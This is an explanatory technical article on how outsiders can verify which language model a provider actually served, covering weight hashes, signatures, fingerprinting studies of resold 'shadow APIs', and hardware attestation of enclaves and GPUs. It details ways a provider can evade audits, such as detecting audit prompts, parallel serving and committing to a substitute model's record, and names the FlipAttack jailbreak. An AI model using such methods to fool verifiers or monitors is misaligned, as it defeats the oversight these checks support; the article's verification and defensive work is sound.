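# Proving which model produced an output

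## What it means for a named model to have produced an output

Companies that run large language models mostly sell access to them through an API, an interface that lets a customer's software send a request and receive text. The request includes the name of a model, and the provider charges that model's price. The customer never sees the machine that runs the model, and the text could have come from a different one. Proving which model produced an output means giving someone outside the provider good reason to believe that the named model, and no other, computed a particular answer.

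The prover is the party that claims a certain model answered (usually the provider), and the verifier is the party that checks. The claimed model, M, is the one the provider names, and a substitute model, M', is any other model that answers in its place. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) lists as substitutes a smaller model of the same family, a compressed copy of M, a version of M with further training, and a model from another family. A provider may run M' to save money, but substitution can also happen without fraud, as when the provider sends requests to a less busy machine that happens to hold a different variant.

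### Weights, forward passes and tokens

A trained model consists of weights, often billions of numbers that training has adjusted, and a description of how to arrange them into layers. The developer saves the weights in a checkpoint file (for a large model, a set of files). To serve the model, a provider copies the weights into its processors' memory.

A tokenizer first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and gives each one a number. The processors then run the input through the network's layers, combining it with the weights at each step. One such run, called a forward pass, produces a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and a sampling rule picks the next token from those scores. The server adds that token to the text and runs another pass, so an answer of 500 tokens takes roughly 500 passes.

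The usual sampling rule turns the logits $\ell$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{\ell_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j/T}}$$

Here $T$ is the temperature. If there are only two tokens, with logits 2 and 1, the first has a 73% chance of being drawn at $T = 1$ and an 88% chance at $T = 0.5$. At temperature zero, the server always takes the most likely token. Many providers also discard unlikely tokens before the draw. Top-k keeps the k most likely tokens, and top-p keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least p. The draw uses random numbers that software generates from a starting value, the seed. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) points out that the same logits, settings and seed give the same draw.

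Quantisation means storing each weight with fewer bits. At 16 bits, a model with 405 billion weights takes up about 810 gigabytes. Using 8 bits roughly halves that, so the provider needs fewer processors. Rounding error shifts the logits slightly, which changes some of the answers. Whether the quantised model still counts as M depends on what the provider promised.

### Hashes, commitments and Merkle trees

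A cryptographic hash function takes data of any length and returns a short string of fixed length, 256 bits for the common SHA-256. Changing one bit of a checkpoint file produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a feasible way to construct two files with the same SHA-256 hash. A developer can therefore publish the hash of a weights file as a commitment, a short value that fixes the data. If the developer later has to produce the file, anyone can detect a substitute by checking it against the published hash.

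That check needs the whole file. A Merkle tree lets the verifier check one piece at a time. Split the file into four pieces, W1 to W4, and write H for the hash function and ‖ for joining two strings end to end:

- the leaves are h1 = H(W1), h2 = H(W2), h3 = H(W3) and h4 = H(W4);
- the nodes above them are h12 = H(h1 ‖ h2) and h34 = H(h3 ‖ h4);
- the root is r = H(h12 ‖ h34).

The developer publishes only r. Suppose the verifier asks for W3. The prover sends W3, h4 and h12. The verifier hashes W3 to get h3, joins it to h4 and hashes to get h34, joins that to h12 and hashes again, then compares the result with r. This exchange is called an opening of the commitment. To pass off an altered W3, the prover would have to find two different inputs with the same hash. Openings stay small as the file grows. For a file of about a million pieces (2^20), the prover sends the requested piece and 20 hashes.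 The method works for any long record, including the intermediate numbers of a computation. In this example, the verifier learns that W3 belongs to the committed file, but not whether any processor ever used it.

### More than the weights

Karvonen and colleagues treat the provider's promise as a specification that covers the architecture and weights, the numerical precision, the sampling settings and the seed. Experience with Kimi K2 suggests that this list is incomplete.

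The Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of its model Kimi K2, so many vendors can host it. Customers noticed that the vendors' versions behaved differently, so Moonshot built a test to compare them with its own. EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* describes how the tester replays a fixed set of prompts against a vendor and compares the resulting tool calls (structured requests to outside software, such as a search engine) with those from Moonshot's API. Karvonen and colleagues report that some vendors reached only 61–72% similarity. For a later model in the series, Moonshot's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* attributes a significant portion of users' odd benchmark scores to misuse of the sampling settings. Further tests then found differences between the official API and third-party ones that Moonshot describes as widespread.

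vLLM's debugging report *Chasing 100% Accuracy* shows how much the output of the same weights can vary. An engineer ran Moonshot's published Kimi K2 on vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving models, with a test of about 4,000 requests. The first run produced 218 valid tool calls, compared with 1,286 from Moonshot's own API. Most of the failures came from the chat template, a short script that assembles the conversation into a single string of tokens. vLLM had silently dropped a parameter, and the prompt lacked the marker that opens the assistant's turn. After Moonshot corrected the template and its configuration, the count rose to about 1,000. Much of the remaining gap came from software that Moonshot runs around the model. Its API rewrites the identifiers of earlier tool calls into the expected format before the model reads them, and it blocks tokens that would call a tool the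 customer has not offered.

The repair changed the files around the weights but not the weights themselves, so a hash of the weights would have matched in both the broken and repaired runs. Sampling can also go wrong while the weights stay the same. Karvonen and colleagues describe a bug at the AI company Anthropic that for weeks kept the most likely tokens from being chosen, so some replies to English prompts contained Thai or Chinese characters.

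A system prompt, the text that an operator places ahead of the user's, also changes the output. Cai and colleagues told models from Google, Mistral and Alibaba in a system prompt that they were LLaMA, and the models' answers about their own identity became much less accurate. Asking a model its name is therefore poor evidence of which model it is. A claim that "Kimi K2 answered" could mean that the output was computed with the published weights, or that the whole service behaves like the developer's. Anyone who makes the claim has to say whether it covers precision, tokenizer and template, system prompt, sampling settings, and any software that edits the input or output.

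### When the provider switches models openly

Routing also belongs on that list, because several models can answer requests sent to one model name. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, is one example. Safety classifiers, separate programs that screen traffic, can decline a request, and Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains how a developer can have another Claude model answer instead. The response then contains a field with the name of the model that produced it. For about an hour afterwards, later requests in the same conversation that allow fallback may skip Fable 5 and go straight to the substitute. If the classifier steps in halfway through a streamed answer, the second model continues from the first one's partial text, so both models produced part of the answer. Developers have to turn fallback on in the API, but it is on by default in Anthropic's own apps, which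 show a notice and label the answer, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, monitors similarly route GPT-5.3-Codex requests that look like risky hacking work to the less capable GPT-5.2, and the request logs record which model responded.

All of this is declared, and a customer who reads the field knows what the provider reports. Anthropic originally planned not to tell users about its handling of one category of requests. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*, Anthropic announced in the technical document published with Fable 5 that it would lower the quality of answers to prompts that seemed aimed at building competing models, in a way that "will not be visible to the user". Researchers objected, partly because nobody could benchmark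 such a model with confidence. The next evening, Anthropic promised to switch visibly to Claude Opus 4.8 instead, and apologized in a statement that the software developer Simon Willison quoted on his weblog. The model field is a statement by the provider, so it is useful when the provider is honest and its systems work, but it is not evidence in a dispute about either.

### The four links of a full proof

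To replace the provider's word with evidence, a proof has to establish four links between the model's public name and the text on the customer's screen.

1. The name link ties the public name to one commitment to the weights. It fails if the provider quietly points the name at a new file, or shows different hashes to different people.
2. The loading link ties that commitment to the weights that sit in the processors' memory while they handle the request. A correct hash of a file on disk leaves this open.
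3. The computation link ties the weights in memory to the forward pass. The processors must run the input through these weights, at the promised precision, even if the memory holds another model as well.
4. The answer link ties the forward pass to the text that this customer received for this request. Sampling falls here, since a forward pass yields only scores. So does request binding, which means tying a piece of evidence to a single request and answer so that the provider cannot reuse it for another.

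Every known method secures some of these steps better than others, and a provider who wants to cheat needs only one weak step. For example, it could compute an answer with M but send the customer one from M'. If M includes a particular template or temperature, the commitment and the evidence for each later step must cover that setting too.

### Open and closed weights

With open weights, the verifier can check the checkpoint on its own by downloading it and comparing its hash with the published one, which largely secures the name link. It can also run a reference copy, a trusted copy of M, and compare behaviour. This takes substantial hardware, since Moonshot AI says its full vendor check takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each.

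Outsiders can do none of this when the weights are closed. A company can publish a hash of its secret file, but nobody else can recompute it, and the hash alone doesn't show whether the file is the model that earned the published test scores. A developer could let an auditor inspect the file in confidence, but everyone else would then rely on the auditor to confirm that the file is the named model. Otherwise, outsiders can compare a suspicious service only with the developer's own API, which may change without notice.

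### Test results and the models behind them

This matters especially to evaluators of AI systems, because a test result describes the model that answered the questions. The result applies to a deployed service only if the service runs the same model with settings that match in the relevant respects.

Even an openly declared fallback makes it harder to attribute results to one model. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 ranked at or near the top of several tests when testers counted Opus 4.8's answers to the questions Fable 5 had refused. Its ranking dropped significantly when they scored refusals as failures or measured the two models separately. Inspect, the evaluation software of the UK's AI Security Institute, now records which model served each generation. The institute's *Fallbacks* warns that without a fallback, a refusal typically scores zero and looks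 the same as a real failure at the task.

Undeclared substitution is worse, and researchers have begun to measure it. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied resellers they call "shadow APIs". These services offer models such as GPT-5 and Gemini in countries where the developers do not sell them, and do not document where the answers come from. The researchers found 17 such services in the code behind 187 research papers, 116 of which had passed peer review. They then tested 24 endpoints in depth, covering eight models at each of three popular services.

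Zhang and colleagues mainly used fingerprinting, in which the auditor sends a fixed set of queries, measures how far the responses lie from those of known models in a reference database, and takes the nearest match. Eleven of the 24 endpoints (45.83%) matched a model other than the one on sale, and another three matched the right name at a suspiciously large distance. An endpoint sold as GPT-4o-mini, for example, looked like Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. When the researchers tested the method on endpoints whose models they knew, it wrongly flagged 3% of honest cases and missed 5% of substitutions. A 3% rate of false flags would account for about one of the eleven mismatches.

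The fingerprint is much less reliable for identifying the substitute. Two endpoints sold as GPT-5 matched GLM-4-9B most closely, an open model with nine billion weights, yet they scored only about 2 to 8 percentage points below the real GPT-5 on a hard mathematics test. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a substitute can perform similarly to the claimed model on standard tests, but that is hard to believe of a model this small, since Qwen2.5-7B scored 3.33% when they ran it on the same test. More likely, the true backend was missing from the reference database, or something else in the service distorted the responses, and GLM-4-9B was merely the closest entry. Zhang and colleagues also caution that a match supports an identity but doesn't prove it.

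Gemini-2.5-flash had the opposite problem. It passed the fingerprint check at all three services, but on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, it scored 83.82% through Google's API and about 37% through each of the resellers. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that the resellers ran the authentic model with its reasoning budget cut or switched off to save money. If so, the resellers used the right weights, but their claim to be serving Gemini-2.5-flash was still false in the way that mattered to a user with a medical question.

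The same problem affects safety research. FlipAttack is a method for tricking models into answering harmful requests. On one standard set of requests, the official Gemini-2.5-flash reached a harmfulness score of 0.90 under this attack, while the three resellers' versions reached about 0.67. A researcher who had tested through a reseller would have published a misleadingly low score for Gemini-2.5-flash, based on a model that Google does not serve.

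## What a hash of the weights proves, and how a provider can cheat behind it

Publishing a hash of the weights is about the easiest defense a developer can offer against substitution, and it works well for anyone who holds the file. If the hash of a downloaded checkpoint matches the one on the developer's page, and that hash really came from the developer, then the file was not corrupted in the download or altered by someone else.

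A mismatch is much less informative than a match because it doesn't show whether someone changed one weight, replaced the whole model, or only saved the same weights in another file format. A hash also doesn't verify a file's label, which a person chooses, so a file with the correct hash can have the wrong name.

### The Pythia-2.8B checkpoints

Hashing revealed duplicate weights in Pythia, a family of open models that the research group EleutherAI published with checkpoints from many stages of training. Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, used eight checkpoints from each of six sizes of Pythia to study how a model's internal representations change as it learns. Xun's software hashed every weights file before using it and required that no two checkpoints in a series have the same hash. The 2.8-billion-parameter series failed this check because files labeled with different training steps contained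 identical weights, so a study of change over time would have compared a model with itself. Xun points out that checking the file sizes, or that the files load, would not have revealed the problem.

Li (2026), in *Learning (to reproduce Pythia 2.8b) pretraining*, traced the fault through five generations of repositories. EleutherAI had released the model in two versions, a standard one and one trained on text with duplicates removed. In the newest generation, only the standard version was corrupt, but in two ways. The single-file formats held the same weights at every checkpoint. The weights in the multi-file format changed from step to step, but each checkpoint was a copy of the deduplicated model at that step. Xun's rule would not catch this second fault by itself, because the hashes within the series differ. Somebody has to compare them with the hashes of the deduplicated series. Li reports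 that EleutherAI is now fixing the files.

Li wanted to know whether EleutherAI had trained the "deduplicated" 2.8-billion model on the deduplicated text at all. Li couldn't use hashes to check this, because when training was resumed from the first checkpoint on both versions of the text, no run reproduced the published weights bit for bit. Li instead measured how far each run's weights were from the published ones. In the closest runs, the distance was 2.36 for the standard text and 2.63 for the deduplicated text, and the standard text was closer in every set of experiments with this model. For a much smaller Pythia model used as a control, the deduplicated text was closer, as its label implies. Li calls the evidence "convincing but not conclusive". If Li is right, the deduplicated model is mislabeled, and anyone who downloads it and checks its hash will still get a match.

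### What a signature adds

A hash alone doesn't identify who published it. In model signing, the developer uses a private key to compute a signature over the hash, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature came from the holder of the private key.

*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a common format for such signatures, developed by an industry group called the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). The model's developer lists every file in the release with its hash and signs the whole list. The list can include the configuration and the tokenizer as well as the weights, so the signature covers more of M than a hash of the weights alone. Checking it would reveal an altered tokenizer file in a vendor's copy, for example, but not serving software that reads the correct files and then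 drops a parameter, as vLLM did with Kimi K2.

Developers must then keep a private key safe for years. The open-source project Sigstore avoids this problem by using keys that are needed only briefly. According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the training software first uses an ordinary login service to show who is running it. Sigstore then issues that identity a certificate valid just long enough to sign one model. The signature and certificate go into a public log, where users can still check them after the certificate expires. The log also lets a company notice when a rogue insider signs a model in its name. Google (2025) adds that a public log prevents a publisher from showing different files to different users under one name, which is one way the name link can fail.

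Developers are starting to sign their models. NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* states that the company signs every model it publishes in its NGC catalog. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes an experiment in which Kaggle, Google's model-sharing site, automatically signs each upload under the uploader's identity. Users can then distinguish a model uploaded by Meta's account from one that only has "Meta" in its title.

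However, the guarantee covers only the file. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from CoSAI, an industry coalition on AI security, limits it to the time between signing and verification. To verify, the user recomputes the hashes of the files on disk and compares them with the signed list. A fine-tuned or quantised version of the model needs a new signature. CoSAI treats every signed statement as a claim "as attested by identity A" and leaves the user to decide whether to believe A. A signature on a false statement is still valid, and the only remedy CoSAI offers is to trust the signer less afterwards.

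In its announcement, Google promises that users can verify that an application runs exactly the model its developers created. That holds for users who run the application themselves, but an API customer has no files to check. If anyone verifies the signature, it is the provider, who then reports the result.

### From the file on disk to the answer

Suppose a provider sells access to a model M with 70 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, and has published the correct hash of its weights. The server goes through these steps to turn the weights file into the output the customer sees.

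1. Check. The provider hashes the files on its disk and gets the published value. At that moment, the disk holds M.
2. Read. The serving program opens the files and copies their contents into memory. Unless something checks each block during the read, the program accepts whatever the disk holds by then.
3. Convert. The program may rearrange the weights, split them among several processors or quantise them. This produces new data with a different hash, even when the operator does everything right, so the published value no longer matches anything that the program works with.
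4. Load. The converted weights go into GPU memory, where there may be room for other models as well.
5. Compute. The provider's software decides which of the loaded models handles the request, and runs the forward passes.
6. Sample and return. The software picks the tokens, puts the text together and writes a model name into the response.

The published hash constrains the first step and, with additional mechanisms, can constrain the second. After the second step, the provider could replace, edit or ignore the weights, and the file on disk would still match the published hash.

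Even the gap between the first two steps leaves room for a swap. Security engineers call this gap "time of check to time of use", and CoSAI recommends keeping it short by verifying the files immediately before loading them. That helps an honest operator guard against intruders, but it is less useful against a dishonest operator, who controls the machine and can change the disk after the check. Tinfoil (2026), a hosting company, gives this as its reason for not relying on signatures. Its product runs the server inside an enclave (hardware that isolates a program from the machine's operator), where the operating system checks every block as the server reads it. Tinfoil notes that this check, too, no longer covers the weights once they are in GPU memory.

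The hashed files can also differ from the running model by accident. A server may run for weeks without a restart. If an engineer replaces the files on disk during that time, a new hash will match the new release while the server keeps using the old model, which is still loaded in memory.

### What the cheat is worth

Liu (2026), in *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs*, describes the temptation. A customer who pays for a 70-billion-parameter model cannot tell it from a 7-billion one that happens to answer that customer's questions well. The size of the saving is a matter of arithmetic, not measurement. A common rule of thumb is that a forward pass takes about 2 operations per parameter for each token. A model with 70 billion parameters then needs 140 billion operations per token, and one with 8 billion needs 16 billion. By serving the smaller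 one, the provider saves

$$\frac{140 - 16}{140} \approx 0.886$$

or nearly 89% of the computation on every token. For an answer of 500 tokens, that is 8 trillion operations instead of 70 trillion. The smaller model also fits into 16 gigabytes of memory at 16 bits, while the larger one takes 140. The rule of thumb leaves out some work that grows with the length of the text, and a provider's bill doesn't follow the operation count exactly, but the order of magnitude is right.

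The provider only has to hash the model once. Tinfoil needed about four minutes to package and hash a 183-gigabyte model, including writing out a new copy of it. The published hash stays correct for as long as the file exists, no matter how many answers come from the other model.

A provider who wants to pocket the difference can do it in at least three ways, depending on what evidence customers ask for.

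### Forgery 1: the true hash of M, and answers from M'

The simplest way to cheat is to publish the correct hash of M but serve M'. Every check on the file succeeds because the file is genuine. A customer can download the open weights, confirm the hash and verify the developer's signature. An auditor could even visit the data centre and hash M on the provider's disk.

To catch this, the verifier has to check something that depends on the computation. It can compare the service's answers with those of a reference copy, or use fingerprinting, which needs only ordinary access and which Zhang and colleagues used on the shadow APIs. Such tests can expose a model from another family or a much smaller one, though with some errors. A lightly quantised copy of M is harder to tell from M, because most of its answers will be the same. An inference proof would also catch the forgery, because the prover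 would have to show that the output follows from the committed weights. So would hardware evidence that covers the loading of the weights and what happens to them afterwards.

### Forgery 2: a consistent record of the wrong model

Suppose customers demand evidence about the computation itself. The provider agrees to record the activations (the intermediate numbers of each forward pass) and to send the root of a Merkle tree over that record with every answer.

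A provider can pass the commitment check while running a substitute model, M', throughout. It commits to a record of what M' actually computed, so when the verifier asks for entries, the provider opens them and every hash matches. The commitment shows only that nobody altered the record afterward. *TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) includes this attack in its threat model, describing a provider who runs a cheaper model and commits "consistently to the incorrect transcript". The paper states that the commitment checks do not establish where the committed numbers came from.

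The verifier catches the substitution by recomputing some entries with M's weights. Suppose one step of M multiplies an activation by 3, and the same step of M' multiplies it by 2. If the input is 5, a provider running M' gets 10 and commits to both numbers. The verifier opens them, finds that they match the root, and multiplies 5 by M's weight. It gets 15, which doesn't match the recorded 10.

Baser and colleagues do this for a sample of entries in a real network. The verifier has to allow for some difference, because processors round in different ways even when the provider is honest. This means a provider may escape detection if M' is closely related to M. In their tests, the method detected 99% of runs in which the provider skipped layers, and 90% of those in which it reduced the weights to 4 bits. The verifier also needs M's weights, so only the developer of a closed model, or an auditor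 it trusts, could recompute the entries.

Liu instead compares the committed activations with patterns that M is known to produce on reference prompts. Both methods use information about M from outside the record. Without it, a verifier could open every entry in the tree and still not know which model produced them.

### Forgery 3: parallel serving

In parallel serving, the provider answers users with M' and runs M only to produce evidence for audits. Because the evidence comes from M, it passes the checks that expose the second forgery.

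The crudest way for a provider to cheat is to detect when it is being audited. For example, a dishonest vendor who knows the prompts in Moonshot's vendor test could send those prompts to the right model and everything else to a cheaper one, and still pass the test. Auditors can make this harder by sending requests that look like ordinary traffic from ordinary accounts.

The other version works even when the audit concerns an answer that a real customer received. Liu describes it as a weakness of SVIP, an earlier method in which the verifier asks the provider for a secret transformation of the model's activations. Because the request comes after the provider has served the answer, the provider can generate the answer with M' and run M only once the request arrives. Liu built a check of this kind for comparison, and every substitute in the experiments passed it this way.

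Audits reduce the provider's saving very little. If verifiers audit one answer in a hundred, the provider uses 16 billion operations per token on M' and, on average, another 1.4 billion on M. By the same rule-of-thumb arithmetic, that is almost 88% fewer operations than if it honestly ran M for every answer.

Recomputing activations does not catch a provider that has run M over the customer's prompt followed by text that M' wrote, because the results are M's true activations for that text. The verifier can catch the provider by checking the tokens. M's scores at each position, together with the promised settings and seed, determine which token M would have picked, and M' will sometimes have picked a different one. At temperature zero, the verifier only has to look for places where the customer's text departs from M's top choice, allowing for near ties. So the audit has to cover the answer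 link, and the evidence has to be bound to the text the customer received. If it were bound only to the prompt, the provider could show a different answer that M really wrote.

Liu's remedy is to make the provider commit to its record before it learns which entries the verifier will ask for, so that M has to run for every answer instead of one in a hundred. In the 70-billion example, the provider would then spend 156 billion operations per token, about 11% more than honest service requires. Liu timed the double run on one server setup, where it took 0.97 times as long as honest service, so cheating would save very little money at best. The double run is a little faster than you would expect from the operation count, probably because M can read a finished text in one pass instead of generating it token by token.

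Liu concedes that the commitment does not prove that the provider computed the record from the request it served, and that the argument at this point is economic. That argument does not apply to a provider with another motive. A company that wants auditors to see a well-behaved model while its customers get a different one may be willing to pay to run both.

### Why more hashing doesn't help

A provider could easily return the hash of M with every response, but this would not prove that M produced the response. The hash is a constant 32 bytes, so the provider's software can attach it to text from M' or to text that a person typed. The customer could also have copied the same hash from the developer's page.

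The provider could also sign each response, with the signature covering the request, the answer and the hash of M. The provider could then no longer deny having made the claim, which would matter in court or in a refund dispute, and nobody could move the signature to a different answer. If later evidence showed that M' was running, the customer could prove that the provider had signed a false statement. But the customer would still need that evidence, because the provider can sign the hash of M whichever weights its processors used.

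Hashing the files again every hour catches accidental damage and tampering by outsiders. A provider running the first forgery still passes every check, because M sits untouched on the disk. The provider could offer to hash the GPU memory instead, but its own program would read the memory and report the result, and that program could return the expected hash whatever the memory contained.

A verifier can at least rule out a memorised answer by sending the provider a fresh random number and asking for the hash of that number joined to the whole weights file. The provider cannot have prepared the result in advance, so it must be able to read M's bytes now. At the speed Tinfoil reported, hashing a 140-gigabyte file would take about three minutes. Outsiders could check the result only for open weights. Even then, a correct reply shows only that the provider can access a copy of M, which a provider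 who practises parallel serving has anyway.

With both the hourly hash and the random challenge, the provider controls the program that produces the evidence and the program that answers customers. Neither check shows that the two programs use the same weights. Showing that requires either a check on the computation itself or hardware that limits what the provider can run.

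## Hardware attestation that reaches the weights

Hardware that limits what the provider can do is already in commercial use. Cloud companies usually run software in virtual machines, several of which share one physical computer and are managed by a program called the hypervisor. Whoever controls the hypervisor can normally read and change anything inside the virtual machines. Two server processor features, Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) and AMD's SEV-SNP, prevent this by making a whole virtual machine an enclave, or "confidential virtual machine". The processor encrypts each confidential virtual machine's memory with its own temporary key, which the hypervisor never receives (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, 2025).

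The provider still chooses what software goes into the enclave, so isolation alone provides no evidence about the model. Attestation provides the evidence. The hardware hashes the software that the enclave starts with and signs the result.

### Measuring and signing a virtual machine

The hypervisor loads the first software into the enclave's memory, and the hardware hashes it before any of it runs. This hash is the launch measurement. In *C8s* (Asad, McClurg and Andrade, 2026), it covers the firmware, the kernel (the core of the operating system) and the small file system that the kernel starts from. Cai and colleagues also include the kernel command line, which holds settings that the kernel reads as it starts. A dishonest provider can load any software, but it can't choose the hash that the hardware computes.

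Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, in *PAL\*M* (2026), and Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, in *ENCLAVEX* (2026), describe how an Intel machine turns the measurement into a signed report:

1. Software inside the enclave asks the TDX module, a trusted Intel program on the same processor, for a report. It can add a small amount of data of its own, which goes into a field called REPORTDATA.
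2. The processor computes an authentication code over the launch measurement, a measurement of the TDX module and REPORTDATA. The key for this code never leaves the hardware.
3. The hypervisor carries the report to the quoting enclave, a small separate enclave for signing reports. The quoting enclave checks the authentication code, so the hypervisor can't alter the report on the way.
4. The quoting enclave signs the report with its attestation key. A key that belongs to that particular processor has signed the attestation key, and Intel certifies the processor's key.

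The verifier follows these signatures up to Intel's certificate. AMD's chain is shorter because a security processor on the chip signs the report directly with a key that AMD certifies.

A valid signature only shows that the report came from genuine hardware. In the system Asad and colleagues describe, the verifier also compares the launch measurement with an expected value, checks that the firmware is recent enough, and confirms that the report contains the random number sent with the request, so that the provider can't replay an old report. The firmware version matters because researchers keep finding flaws in TDX and SEV-SNP that the manufacturers have to fix with updates.

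The measurement is a hash, so it is useful only to someone who knows which software produces it. Cai and colleagues therefore require the provider to publish the source code of its serving software, even if the model stays secret. Their demonstration service also links to the firmware, kernel and starting file system, so a customer can recompute the expected measurement.

### What a GPU report covers

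The GPU does nearly all of a language model's arithmetic, but it is a separate device outside the CPU's protection. NVIDIA added a confidential mode to its data-centre GPUs with the H100 generation. The mode works only with a confidential virtual machine, which controls the GPU.

The GPU has its own chain of signatures. NVIDIA burns an identity key into each chip during manufacturing. According to Schambach and colleagues, the GPU creates an attestation key each time it boots and signs that key with the identity key. Software in the virtual machine then sends a random number, and the GPU returns a signed report containing that number and measurements of the GPU's state. The verifier checks the certificates, asks NVIDIA whether it has revoked any of them, and compares the measurements with the reference values that NVIDIA publishes for that version of the driver and firmware. Intel's documentation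 describes two independent verifiers for a combined system, Intel's service for the processor and NVIDIA's for the GPU.

Version 3.0 of NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists 31 claims that a check of a single GPU can return. They include the device's identifier, the driver and firmware versions, the state of the certificates, and whether secure boot and debugging are on. The word "model" in the list refers to the model of the GPU. None of the claims covers a neural network, its weights or the program that uses them, so a GPU that runs M and one that runs M' can produce the same claims.

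Evidence about the weights therefore has to come from the software in the virtual machine that sends them to the GPU. The verifier also needs to know that the processor and the GPU are connected to each other. When the virtual machine starts, the driver and the GPU agree on secret keys that protect the traffic between them. Chantasantitam and colleagues also include the GPU's attestation in the evidence that the processor signs. If the provider attached a GPU without a confidential mode, that attestation would be missing.

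### The weights arrive after launch

Suppose a provider starts an enclave with an unmodified, open-source copy of vLLM. A customer recomputes the launch measurement, finds that it matches, and checks every signature. The server then loads whatever weights are on the provider's disk, which could be those of M'. The attestation report is still correct because it describes the machine at launch, before the server read any weights.

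The same problem arises with containers (packaged programs) that a machine downloads after it has started. Asad and colleagues' remedies all restrict the download through something in the measured software, such as a list of permitted hashes or the public key of the customer who has to approve each package. For weights, there are three main options.

The most direct way to attest to the weights is to build them into the image that the hardware measures at launch, so that any change to them changes the measurement. But this is inflexible. A provider with twenty models needs twenty complete images and has to rebuild all of them whenever the serving software is updated. Tinfoil decided against this approach because most of the image is the same whichever model it serves. The size of the weights is also a problem if they have to be in memory at launch.

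### Hashing the weights at startup

Measured software can also load the weights and then hash them. The launch measurement identifies the program that did the hashing, and the program reports the hash. The customer can read the program's source code and check that the enclave runs it, which rules out a program that just returns the expected hash. A program that only the provider can inspect doesn't give the customer this assurance.

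Chantasantitam and colleagues built a system of this kind, called PAL\*M, on an Intel processor and an H100. The enclave copies the model into its protected memory, hashes it there and runs the requested operation. The model's hash is not part of the launch measurement. For a single answer, the enclave also hashes the tokenizer, the question and the response. It then places these hashes in REPORTDATA, together with the verifier's challenge, and requests a signed report. The verifier compares the model's hash with the value it expects.

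The provider controls the disk, so if the program hashed a file and then reopened it to load the weights, the provider could swap the file in between. PAL\*M avoids this by hashing what is already in protected memory. *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026) describes a stricter version, in which the program builds the model directly from the bytes it has just checked, without reopening the file.

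Hashing a whole model takes time. With Llama-3.1-8B, a 15-gigabyte model, a single answer took 43.3 seconds, including 27 for hashing, instead of 14.5. A session of 50 questions took 256 seconds instead of 227, because the system hashed the model only once. Other designs hash even less often. *KNOX* (2026) hashes the weights once per run, and *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) hashes them once at startup and reuses the hash in every later report. Both depend on the weights staying unchanged in memory after that.

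The researchers also checked PAL\*M's protocol with Tamarin, a program for proving properties of security protocols, and found no way for a dishonest host to forge or replay a report under their assumptions. One assumption is that the GPU and the virtual machine form a single trusted unit, so the proof does not cover an attempt to reassign the GPU.

### Modelwrap and verified disk reads

PAL\*M records which weights the enclave loaded and leaves the verifier to object. The remaining option is to make the enclave refuse the wrong weights. Tinfoil's open-source tool Modelwrap does this with dm-verity, a part of the Linux kernel that checks data against a Merkle tree each time a program reads from the disk. Android phones have used it since 2013 to detect changes to their system software. Tinfoil describes these steps:

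1. Modelwrap downloads one exact version of a model from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, and checks the files against the site's checksums. It also puts the files into a standard layout, so that anyone who repeats the process gets the same result.
2. It packs the weights and configuration files into a read-only disk image. A writable disk would not work, because any change would invalidate the tree.
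3. It divides the image into blocks of 4 kilobytes and builds a Merkle tree over them. The root of this tree is the public commitment to the model.
4. Tinfoil writes the root on the kernel command line. The launch measurement covers the command line, and therefore the root.
5. When vLLM reads the weights, dm-verity hashes each block and follows the tree up to the root. If the result matches, vLLM receives the block. Otherwise the read fails with an error.

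The hardware still measures only the launch, and the weights are still on an untrusted disk. But the launch state now includes both the root and the code that enforces it. vLLM needs no changes because the kernel does the checking.

A provider could try to load M' in several ways, but each one either fails or changes the launch measurement. If the provider changes a block of weights on the disk, the block no longer matches the tree. If it also replaces the tree, the new tree has a different root from the one on the command line. Changing the command line, or using a kernel that skips the check, changes the launch measurement, which the customer can compare with the expected one before sending a prompt.

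The root identifies the model only if someone has established which files it stands for. With an open model, a customer can run Modelwrap on the same published files and compare roots. A match connects those files to the enclave, but it can't correct a wrong label on them, such as the one Li suspects on Pythia's deduplicated model.

Tinfoil's own published measurements show that the hash tree adds about 0.8% to the size of the image. This matches the design, in which each 4,096-byte block needs a 32-byte hash, or 0.78% of the block's size. The upper levels of the tree add very little because each node combines 128 hashes. For a 140-gigabyte model, the tree has about 34 million blocks at the bottom and only four levels of hashes above them.

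Preparing the image is slow but happens once per model, and took 13 minutes and 25 seconds for the 554 gigabytes of Kimi K2. The delay in loading is the bigger drawback. When every block had to come from a fast disk, reading the model took about 80% longer with verification. Tinfoil expects a newer Linux version to speed up such reads by roughly 35%. Once the weights are in GPU memory, dm-verity has no more blocks to check, so it doesn't slow down the answers.

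### After the weights leave the disk

It also adds no protection at that point. From then on, the weights stay unchanged only if the enclave blocks outside changes and makes none itself.

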